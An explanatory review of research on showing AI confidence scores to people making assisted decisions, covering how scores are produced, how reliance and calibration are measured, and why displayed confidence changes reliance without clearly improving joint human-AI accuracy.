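# Why displaying AI confidence shifts trust without raising joint human-AI accuracy

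## Confidence scores, reliance and how a human-AI team is judged

An AI decision aid recommends an answer and leaves the final choice to a person. A hospital might use one to predict which patients will soon need readmission, and a judge deciding on bail might see a prediction of whether the defendant will reoffend. This keeps a person accountable for the decision, and the hope is that the person and the model will catch some of each other's mistakes. Many aids show a confidence score with each recommendation, which is the AI's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is correct. For instance, an aid that flags a hotel review as fake might print "82%" beside the flag.

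A confidence score seems useful because an AI's overall accuracy doesn't show how likely it is to be right in a particular case. In experiments, people follow confident predictions more readily than doubtful ones, but their final decisions are seldom more accurate than the AI's predictions alone. Explaining how both can be true requires specifying what the score is, what counts as following it, and what the final decisions are compared with.

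### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a person is trying to spot fake hotel reviews. They read a review and commit to an answer, then see the AI's answer and its confidence score. If the two answers match, the person normally has nothing left to decide. If they differ, the person either keeps their first answer or switches to the AI's.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write this down as a choice between two predictions. The case has a true label $Y$. The person predicts $\hat{Y}_h$ with confidence $c_h$, the AI predicts $\hat{Y}_m$ with confidence score $c_m$, and the person then picks an action $A$, which is either $H$ (stay with $\hat{Y}_h$) or $M$ (take $\hat{Y}_m$). The payoff is 1 if the chosen prediction equals $Y$ and 0 otherwise. With that payoff, the best policy is simply the one that gives the highest *team accuracy*, the share of correct final decisions made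 by a person who has seen the AI's output. (A missed tumour costs more than a false alarm, so a clinic might want unequal payoffs. The framework can take them, but plain accuracy is the usual yardstick.)

Some aids show the AI's answer immediately, but most experiments ask for the person's own answer first, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the AI changed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 asked for the person's answer first and 4 showed everything together (a few did both).

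### Where the score comes from

A classifier, a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, needs almost no extra computation to produce a confidence score. It computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest one, and that probability is the score. With two classes, the score can never fall below 50%. Designers can still choose how to display it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI's answers to four-option law-school admission questions and rescaled the scores so that the top two options added up to 100%. An answer with a probability of 40%, against 20% for the runner-up, would then appear as 67%.

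A language model has no ready-made confidence score for a free-form answer, so builders get one in roughly three ways. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a formula or a procedure for each.

One way uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it assigns each token a probability given everything before it. If the answer has $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, the score is their geometric mean:

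$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right)$$

A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6, the geometric mean of the two. Another way is to ask the model the same question $n$ times. If the most frequent answer appears $f^*$ times, the score is $f^*/n$. The last way is to prompt the model for the probability that its answer is correct and use the number it writes.

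A language model's confidence score can come from token probabilities, repeated sampling or a number the model writes itself, and none of these is guaranteed to match the probability that the answer is correct. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to produce those words, and repeated samples measure how stable the answer is. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the model Qwen3-32B to state its confidence across a whole dataset of sentiment judgements. It gave only eight different values, and more than half of its responses were exactly 95%. A person who sees "95%" on most cases learns little about which of them to doubt. Sampling can be coarse too, since the four samples that Merdjanovska and colleagues drew allow only scores of 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Token probabilities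 vary much more finely, but several widely used commercial services do not return them, which often leaves builders with the two coarser methods.

### What the display is for

The score is shown so that people can rely on the AI where its confidence is high and use their own judgement where it is low, a rule of thumb that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) give in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*.

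How high is high enough? Li and Steyvers answer with a switch-point $c^*$, the score at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as the person:

$$c_h = p(y_m = 1 \mid c_m = c^*)$$

Here $y_m = 1$ means that the AI's prediction is correct. Someone who gets 70% of such cases right should keep their own answer when the AI's score is below the level at which the AI also gets 70% right, and take the AI's answer otherwise. This simplest version of the calculation assumes that the person's chance of being right is the same whatever the AI's score, a big assumption that causes much of the trouble discussed later.

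### Measuring whether people follow the AI

"Trust" is the everyday word for what a confidence score is meant to steer, but most of the evidence concerns something narrower. Raees and Papangelis separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The two can part company: a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Reliance here means how far a person's final decisions follow the AI's predictions, and researchers commonly measure it with one of two fractions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines both:

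$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

They look similar but can give very different impressions of the same people. Two careful readers who have never met will agree on most hotel reviews, and nobody would say that one relies on the other. The agreement rate counts all those coincidences as if they were reliance. If $d$ is the share of cases where the person and the AI first disagree, $s$ is the switch rate, and people keep their answer whenever the AI shares it, then

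$$\text{agreement rate} = (1 - d) + d \cdot s$$

The first term is there before the AI has had any influence at all.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of people making decisions with AI advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and people switched to its answer 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People therefore switched in roughly 10% of all cases, or about 29% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Their final answers matched the AI's in about 76% of all cases, but 66% would have matched even if they had never seen its advice.

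*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. If the two recommendations are the same, reliance is undefined. The switch rate estimates this probability and is the better measure whenever the person has given a first answer.

The switch rate does not separate good switches from bad ones, because a person who switches only when the AI is wrong can have the same rate as one who switches only when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore splits the disagreements by whether the AI was correct. Over-reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong, out of all those where it is wrong. Under-reliance is the share in which the person does not switch when the AI is right, out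 of all those where it is right. The figures from Berger and colleagues give an over-reliance of 20% and an under-reliance of 66%, so these people were mostly too reluctant to switch.

Another common definition of over-reliance ignores the person's first answer. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any wrong final answer that matches the AI's counts as over-reliance, even if the person had already settled on it before seeing the AI's answer. This definition has the same problem as the agreement rate.

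### Two things called calibration

Trust calibration means that a person relies on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. A researcher can test for this by sorting the cases by the AI's confidence score and checking whether the switch rate rises with confidence. If the rate stays flat, people are following the AI without regard to how likely each prediction is to be right.

Calibration of the score is a property of the number on the screen, and one can check it with no person in the room. Collect all the predictions that carry a score of about 80% and count how many are correct. If about 80% are, and the other levels match in the same way, the score is calibrated. (This does not guarantee that it separates right predictions from wrong ones at all well, a separate property that goes by the name of discrimination.)

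A score can be calibrated without people's trust being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. People may ignore a perfectly calibrated score, in which case their switch rate stays flat. Or a score may always run ten points too high but still rise and fall with the AI's real chance of being right, so that people who follow it more when it is higher show calibrated trust. The two are easy to confuse because the usual argument for displaying scores is that calibrating them will bring people's reliance into line, which will then improve their accuracy. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a series of user studies based on the belief that better-calibrated scores should mean better assistance. It also cites two that did not support this belief. In one of them, people benefited from seeing scores whether or not the scores were calibrated.

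### Better than what?

Claims that an AI aid "improves decisions" can rest on any of three comparisons, and a result on one provides very little evidence about the others.

The most common way to judge a human-AI team is to compare it with the person working alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) points out that this test is easy to pass when the AI is more accurate than the person. The person can pass it by accepting every recommendation unread.

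Comparing the team with the AI alone is a harder test. A team reaches *complementarity* when it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy, and they call a gain over the person alone augmentation.

Hotel reviews give a clean example of a gain on one comparison and a loss on the other. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had online workers sort genuine reviews from fakes, some of them with help from a simulated AI. As Vaccaro and colleagues report the results, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. The aid was worth 14 points to the people using it. Yet the people cost the AI 4 points, because their overrides did more harm than good. (Participants in this experiment saw short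 notes on the AI's weak spots instead of confidence scores, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

That result differs from those on other tasks. The table shows it next to three others. One, on identifying birds, comes from the same experiment. Bansal and colleagues report the other two, from an earlier study of deceptive reviews and from their own experiment on judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative.

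| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus person | Team minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Deceptive reviews (earlier study) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | +23.5 | −12.4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | +7 | +5 |

The human-AI team that improves most over the person alone also falls furthest short of the AI alone. This happens when the AI is very strong and the human judges are weak, because they can gain a lot of accuracy by following its advice and can lose much of that gain when they don't.

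Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$) but fell short of whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI working alone, so the rest could not be used to check for that shortfall.

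A comparison with the AI alone should also use the AI's accuracy on the same cases that the participants saw. Cabrera and colleagues told people that the AI was 90% accurate but fixed its answers so that it got 73.3% of their cases right, so the comparison should use 73.3%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer, far below the 76% they were given as its approximate past accuracy. The AI's accuracy on the cases they saw may differ from 76%, which makes the exact size of the gap uncertain but is unlikely to account for all of it.

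Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of the confidence score. That requires comparing a team that sees the AI's predictions and scores with a team that sees only the predictions. The beer-review teams achieved complementarity and saw confidence scores, but Bansal and colleagues ran no condition in which people saw the recommendation without the score, so the teams might have reached 89% without it.

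In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) split 445 people into three groups that saw no AI, the AI's prediction, or the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. Their tasks included guessing whether a student would pass a class. People who saw the prediction were more accurate than those with no AI, and people who also saw the uncertainty were slightly more accurate still, though this further gain was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). But only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI itself, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. The uncertainty scores were also unusually good, because the researchers had checked their quality against the true answers before showing them, which cannot be done for a new case in real use.

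## The experiment in which trust changed and accuracy did not

Much later work on displayed confidence builds on an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2020. Half the participants saw a confidence score and half did the same task without one, so the experiment isolates the effect of the score. People who saw the score followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were not measurably more accurate.

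In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter had already examined whether continually updated information about an automated aid's confidence would help people decide when to follow it. They studied aids in high-risk fields such as aviation, where operators usually know only how reliable a system is overall. Zhang and colleagues studied the same question with a machine-learning model and an everyday guessing task.

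### The task

Participants read a profile of an American adult and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes: age, employer, education, marital status, occupation, ethnic background, gender and weekly working hours. The profiles came from the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 census and gives each person's true income bracket.

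Researchers like this task because most people have some idea of who earns what, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) still used it five years later. That paper describes the $50,000 threshold as roughly the middle income of the time, but *Retiring Adult* (2021), a critique of the dataset, puts the 1994 median at $26,000 and $50,000 at the 76th percentile. Anyone who answered "below" to every profile in a random sample would be right about three times in four. A person who thinks in present-day salaries will probably say "above" too often, which may be one reason people did poorly on their own. When Papantonis and Belle (2023) adapted the task in *Why not both?*, they raised the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation.

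The 72 participants, all online crowdworkers, each judged 40 profiles. For each one, they gave an answer, received whatever help their condition allowed, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They then learned the person's true income bracket.

The researchers varied three things, each in two versions, which makes eight conditions with nine people in each:

- Participants either saw the AI's confidence score or did not.
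- They either saw the AI's prediction before choosing or had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
- The AI either used all eight attributes or lacked one that the participant could see.

The score appeared as a frequency, which most people find easier to picture than a probability. Participants read that the model was "correct N times out of 10" on such cases.

Participants earned $3 for taking part, plus 5 cents for each correct final answer and minus 2 cents for each wrong one. Over 40 decisions, someone who got 65% right would have earned a bonus of $1.02, and someone who got 75% right would have earned $1.30. The extra 28 cents was a real but small incentive to make all 40 decisions carefully.

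### Why the AI was right 75% of the time instead of 84%

The AI was 84% accurate on ordinary cases from the dataset but 75% accurate in the experiment. The model was the same, but the accuracy differed because of how the researchers chose the profiles.

Zhang and colleagues split the possible confidence scores, from 50% to 100%, into five bands and showed each participant eight profiles from each band. If the scores are calibrated, the AI should be right about 55% of the time in the lowest band, 65% in the next, and so on up to 95%, for an average of 75% across all the profiles.

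Ordinary data look different because the model's confidence is high for most people. The right-hand column below shows one hypothetical mix of cases that would produce the higher figure.

| Confidence band | AI's expected accuracy | Share of trials in the experiment | Share in ordinary data (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 20% | 10% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 20% | 12% |
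| 80–90% | 85% | 20% | 18% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 20% | 50% |
| AI's overall accuracy | | 75% | 84% |

Sampling cases evenly across confidence levels brought the AI's accuracy closer to that of its users and gave the researchers enough low-confidence cases to see how people treat them. It also gave the confidence score a better chance to help than it would have in daily use. A warning might be useful when the score is below 80%, and 60% of the cases in the experiment were in that range, compared with about a third in the illustrative mix.

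### What happened to reliance

Zhang and colleagues measured trust by the switch rate, which is strictly a measure of reliance. People who saw the confidence score switched to the AI's answer more often overall (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). An F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation among people within each group, and chance alone would produce a value near 1. The p value means that if the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 28.

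The effect of seeing the score also depended on the confidence band (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001), which is the sign of trust calibration. Seeing the score increased switching mainly when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and made much less difference in the lower bands.

These two results aren't equally strong. The F values can be converted into shares of variance (partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to the other factors in the design):

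$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F \cdot df_1}{F \cdot df_1 + df_2}$$

This gives about 7% for the overall rise in switching and about 20% for the dependence on the confidence band. So the evidence that people used the score selectively is much stronger than the evidence that it made them rely on the AI more in general.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test an alternative to the confidence score, a local explanation showing how much each attribute pushed the AI towards its answer on that profile. People could in principle work out from the explanation how sure the AI was. But the explanations did not help participants tell confident predictions from doubtful ones, as Papantonis and Belle note in their summary of the work, and the score worked better for this purpose.

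### What happened to accuracy

People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Showing the AI's confidence score had no significant effect on the team's accuracy. It also had no significant effect on the gap between the team's accuracy and the AI's, so Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the score even brought people closer to complementarity.

Papantonis and Belle describe the experiment as evidence that confidence information is more effective than explanations at improving both trust and joint accuracy, but the experiment found no significant improvement in accuracy.

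Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so participants had little to gain by relying on their own judgement when the model's confidence score was low. They concluded that calibrated trust alone is not enough, and that people must also have knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors.

A rough calculation shows how little room there was. Suppose that people were right 65% of the time in every confidence band. They would beat the AI only in the lowest band, where it was right about 55% of the time, and would tie with it in the next. Someone who used the score perfectly would keep their own answer in the lowest band and take the AI's everywhere else. Their accuracy would be

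$$\frac{65 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95}{5} = 77\%$$

which is two points above the AI alone. With the illustrative mix of ordinary cases, the same policy would gain one point. Even this is optimistic if people find the AI's doubtful cases hard too, because their accuracy in the lowest band would then be below 65%.

The score could have helped participants even if they never beat the AI. Participants who started at 65% could have gained up to ten points by accepting every prediction, so a score that persuaded them to accept more of the confident ones should have produced part of that gain. The lack of a clear gain over the group without scores is therefore more surprising than the failure to beat the AI.

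### When people knew something the AI did not

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem of shared knowledge. In half of the conditions, they trained the AI without one of the eight attributes to give people an advantage. Participants could see that attribute in the profile and knew that the AI had not used it. If people help a team by knowing things the AI doesn't, the confidence score should have been more useful in these conditions, because participants would have had a better reason to overrule a low-confidence prediction.

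Giving people one attribute that the model lacked changed little, probably because the things a census records about a person overlap. Education helps predict occupation, for example, and occupation helps predict working hours. A model that lacks one attribute can infer part of it from the other seven, and the person's advantage is only what remains. That remainder helps only on profiles where it would change the answer and the person knows how much weight to give it.

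The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting whether the score helps more when people have extra knowledge. That requires comparing the score's effect between people with the extra knowledge and people without it, and each group had only 18 people who saw the score and 18 who didn't. The uncertainty in that comparison is twice as large as in the score's overall effect. The result is therefore weak evidence against the value of unique knowledge, and the abstract still lists such knowledge as something success may depend on.

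### How large a gain could the experiment have missed?

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, a guide to this problem, warns that researchers routinely report no effect when their experiment was too small to find one. The size of the experiment gives a rough idea of which gains it could have detected.

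There were 36 people with the score and 36 without, each of whom made 40 decisions, so each arm had 1,440 decisions. If every decision were independent and about 70% were correct, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1440}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, which here means about 3.3 points. Suppose the two arms had come out exactly equal. The 95% confidence interval would still have run from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.3.

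The decisions were not really independent, however. Some people are better at guessing incomes than others, so 40 answers from one person carry less information than 40 answers from 40 people. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they randomise whole clinics instead of patients. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the required sample by a design effect:

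$$DE = 1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations per cluster (40 decisions per person) and $\rho$ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Even a correlation as small as 0.02, a value assumed for illustration, would give a design effect of 1.78 and raise the standard error to about 2.3 points.

The next table gives the approximate chance that an experiment of this size would find a significant difference, for several true gains in accuracy.

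| True gain from the score | Chance of detection, independent decisions | Chance of detection, correlation of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 22% | 14% |
| 3 points | 42% | 26% |
| 5 points | 83% | 59% |
| 10 points | over 99% | 99% |

With 36 people per arm, the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a gain of ten points and had a reasonable chance of detecting one of five, but it would probably have missed a gain of two or three. By the formula that Rutterford and colleagues give for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain requires about 89 people per arm if decisions are independent, and about 158 with the small correlation.

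So it is slightly too strong to say that accuracy did not change. The experiment is evidence against a large gain from showing the score, but a small gain remains possible. A small gain would matter in some settings, such as a hospital, where two extra correct decisions per hundred would be welcome, but it would still be modest compared with the visible change in people's behavior. Vaccaro and colleagues later found no significant effect of displayed confidence across a much larger set of experiments, so the evidence no longer comes only from these 72 people.

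Small samples like this were common in the field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) compared 220 user studies of AI explanations and found that only 26 gave a reason for their sample size. Those 26 also tended to have larger samples.

### Who took part, and what they could answer

Participants in the income experiment learned the correct answer on every trial, which is an advantage over most studies. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis included conditions with this kind of feedback. They argue that people can hardly learn when to rely on an AI if they never find out when it was right. A complete lack of feedback therefore can't explain the income experiment's result. But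 participants saw only eight profiles in each confidence band and would have disagreed with the AI on just some of those, so they had little experience from which to learn how far to trust a 60% prediction. An average over all 40 trials would also hide any improvement towards the end.

The choice of participants is a more serious limitation, because the experiment can't show how experts would have used the confidence score. Zhang and colleagues begin their paper by discussing experts who make high-stakes decisions and have their own knowledge to add, but their participants were crowdworkers with a general sense of who earns more. The model could also learn much of that from the census. A tax inspector or a recruiter might have known which profiles the model was likely to misjudge.

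Participants also had only two possible answers. If the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right, and if they agree on a wrong answer, nothing on the screen gives the person a reason to change it. The format hides shifts in confidence that are too small to change the answer. Someone who begins 90% sure of "above", sees a confident AI answer of "below", and ends up 55% sure of "above" has been strongly influenced by the AI's confidence score, but the experiment records no change because their final answer is still "above".

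## What later experiments and pooled evidence show

The income experiment had 72 participants and a single task, so its result could have been specific to that set-up. The broadest check is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the 106 yielded 370 results.

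### Teams against the better of person and AI

Raw accuracies on such different tasks have no common scale, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' $g$. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation across participants, with a small correction for small samples. For complementarity, the comparison is with whichever partner did better alone:

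$$g \approx \frac{\text{team} - \max(\text{person}, \text{AI})}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner would have done alone (average effect −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (0.64, 0.53 to 0.74).

The beer-review task allows a rough conversion from standard deviations to percentage points. Bansal and colleagues report that the accuracy of unassisted readers on this task had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. On a task like that, the average team would be about 6 points more accurate than a person alone and about 2 points less accurate than the better partner.

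The average also combines two very different results. Teams did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but did better than the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which would explain both results.

Vaccaro and colleagues still found a shortfall in their 2026 update, which covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. This makes it less likely that the rise in the yearly averages, from −0.56 for 2020 to 0.11 for 2023, meant designers were solving the problem.

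Berger and colleagues interpret the 2024 average more hopefully. They suggest it may be low because so few of the experiments gave people feedback to learn from.

### Results with and without a displayed score

Vaccaro and colleagues also checked whether results differed between teams that saw the AI's confidence and teams that didn't. They found no significant difference. The supplement to the 2024 paper gives the averages:

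| | Results | Team minus better partner | Team minus person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

The pooled data are quite compatible with a modest benefit from showing the score, but they do not establish one. In the first column of averages, only the teams without the score fell significantly short of the better partner. The difference between the two averages, which measures the score's effect, is 0.17. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.11 to 0.45. With the spread of the beer-review readers, that range equals anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4.

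The second column shows the opposite pattern, where teams that saw the score gained slightly less over people alone than teams that did not see it. If the score improved decisions, it should have helped on both comparisons.

A likely explanation is that the two groups of experiments used different AIs. Adding up the averages puts the better partner ahead of the person by roughly 0.71 standard deviations where the score was shown and 0.95 where it wasn't, though this is only suggestive because pooled averages don't add up exactly. When an AI has a smaller lead, people gain less by following it and lose less by overruling it, which would produce the results in both columns even if showing the score had no effect.

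As is usual when comparing results across studies, nobody randomly assigned the 106 experiments to show or hide a confidence score. The researchers who showed one may also have chosen different tasks, participants and models, and any of these could create a difference or cancel one out. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor on its own, so their meta-analysis can't separate the factors' effects. They also had not preregistered displayed confidence as a factor, although this matters less for a null result than for a striking positive one.

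Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less effort into confidence displays and explanations and more into factors such as the division of labour. That seems a reasonable guess about where the large gains are, but it doesn't mean that displaying a confidence score has no effect. Testing that requires experiments that vary only the score.

### Three classifiers, one with each group

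*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 crowdworkers sorted 192 noisy images into 16 categories such as bear, boat and clock. Participants chose a category, saw the AI's advice, chose again and then learned the right answer.

The researchers trained three versions of the same image classifier to different degrees. One was well below average human accuracy, one was about equal to it and one was above it. Each participant worked with only one classifier and either saw its confidence or did not, which made six groups of 20 to 24 people.

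| Classifier | Effect of the score on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect of the score on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than people | −23% | +56% |
| About equal to people | no significant effect | +41% |
| Stronger than people | +14% | −30% |

The effects on accuracy are smaller than they may look because they are expressed as changes in odds. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would reach about 82% with the strongest classifier's score. With the weakest classifier's score, someone's accuracy would drop from 70% to about 64%.

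Seeing the AI's confidence score made people change their answers more often when the AI was poor and less often when it was good. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that, with the most accurate classifier, a low score gave people who were already sure of themselves a reason to keep their answers. The least accurate classifier also had the least reliable scores, which may have misled people. Because the AI's accuracy and the quality of its scores varied together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

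Participants who saw the confidence display got a grid of all 16 categories, shaded a darker green where the AI was more confident, while the others saw only the AI's top answer. The grid therefore also let people who thought the top answer was wrong find the AI's second guess, which may be useful in itself. This makes the switching figures harder to interpret, because they count any change of answer, including a change to the second guess.

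The accuracy results are also less secure than their p values suggest. The analysis allowed for how noisy each image was, but the paper mentions no allowance for the fact that each person made 192 of the decisions. For the strongest classifier, the reported interval (2% to 28%) is about as narrow as it would be if all 7,872 decisions were independent. With the correlation of 0.02 assumed earlier for the income experiment, the design effect would be

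$$1 + 191 \times 0.02 = 4.82$$

and the standard errors would be about 2.2 times as large. Neither accuracy effect would then be statistically significant. The effects on switching would survive, though people may well differ more in how readily they switch than in how well they recognise a blurry bear, in which case those effects are shakier too.

### Teams that did beat both partners

The study by Bansal and colleagues is the obvious counterexample to the claim that teams seldom beat the AI. It began by reviewing eight earlier results, including the income experiment, for which it reported 73% accuracy for the team and 75% for the AI. The AI alone had done better in all eight, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's lead had left the human partners few mistakes to catch.

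They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI got 84% of the beer and book reviews right, compared with 87% and 85% for people in pilot tests. On law-school admission questions, the AI got 65% right and people got 67%. They also offered bonuses on the review tasks for accuracy above 90% and 95%, levels nobody could reach by copying the AI.

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's prediction and confidence outperformed both unassisted people and the AI alone. The relative improvement over unassisted people was only 2.2% for book reviews but 20.1% for the law-school questions. Adding explanations to the confidence score produced no significant further improvement.

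The experiment can't show how much the confidence score contributed, because no group saw the prediction without it. Bansal and colleagues left out a prediction-only group on purpose, reasoning that most models can produce a score and that prediction plus score is a tougher baseline for explanations to beat. That was sensible for a study of explanations, but it means the result could equally be due to the matched accuracies, the bonuses, the immediate feedback or the removal of ambiguous reviews.

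In a more recent experiment, reported in *Is Confidence All You Need?*, Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) had 100 people choose between two simulated robots with advice from an AI that stated its confidence. People made better decisions when that confidence was well calibrated than when it was poorly calibrated. A poorly calibrated score can evidently do harm, but this comparison, too, doesn't show whether a well-calibrated score is better than none.

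### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent work does include groups or sessions without a score, and some of it uses language models or clinicians.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from the language model GPT-4o mini. Participants did not work in medicine, but they could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no confidence information. Another saw a single confidence score, written by the model, for the whole answer. Another saw shading on individual words, which was darker where the model's confidence in its wording was lower.

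*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes two comparisons of this kind, with 20 people in each group. One used law-school questions, and the other used visual puzzles where participants work out a missing panel. As in the image experiment, the display gave a probability for every answer option, so it revealed the AI's second choice as well as its confidence.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked through sessions of ten images, first without the AI, then with its diagnosis alone, and then with probabilities added.

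| Experiment | Reliance, without score → with score | Team accuracy, without score → with score | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, one score per answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Agreement rate: 67.4% → 65.7% | 65.7% → 61.7% | 50% |
| Medical questions, shading on words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Agreement rate: 67.4% → 73.0% | 65.7% → 64.8% | 50% |
| Law-school questions (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance*) | Agreement when the AI was right: 62.5% → 55.0% | 48.5% → 47.0% | 60% |
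| Visual puzzles (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance*) | No significant difference | No significant difference (60.5% with score) | 60% |
| Breast ultrasound (Rezaeian and colleagues) | Agreement rating: 3.22 → 3.04 for low scores, 3.33 for high scores | 73.8% → 65.1% for low scores, 72.3% for high scores | about 81% |

None of these displays significantly improved accuracy, but their effects on reliance varied much more. Word shading most clearly reproduced the original puzzle, since it significantly raised agreement with the AI while accuracy stayed about the same. The single score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement, though it made people slightly less confident in their own answers.

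The medical questions show no sign that the single score led people to follow the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, an improvement that an unchanged agreement rate could hide. With the score, people agreed with correct answers less often (77% compared with 83%) and with wrong answers slightly more often (55% compared with 52%). Both shifts are in the unhelpful direction, though neither was reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model was often overconfident when wrong, so its scores may have given people little help in telling correct answers from wrong ones.

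On the law-school questions, the score seems to have made people more sceptical in general. They accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers but found the right answer more often when the AI was wrong (35.0% of the time, up from 27.5%). The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so the change in accuracy was

$$0.6 \times (55.0 - 62.5) + 0.4 \times (35.0 - 27.5) = -4.5 + 3.0 = -1.5$$

percentage points. The extra doubt was about as large for good advice as for bad, so it gained nothing overall.

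Lack of room for improvement doesn't explain that result. Another group in the same experiment saw explanations written by a language model and got 72.5% right, well above the AI's own 60%. People were evidently capable of catching many of the AI's mistakes on these questions, but the probabilities did little to help them do it. On the visual puzzles, participants rated the probability display clearer than the explanations they could have had instead, and it was still no significant improvement on the bare prediction. (That comparison is muddied by the use of different models for different groups.)

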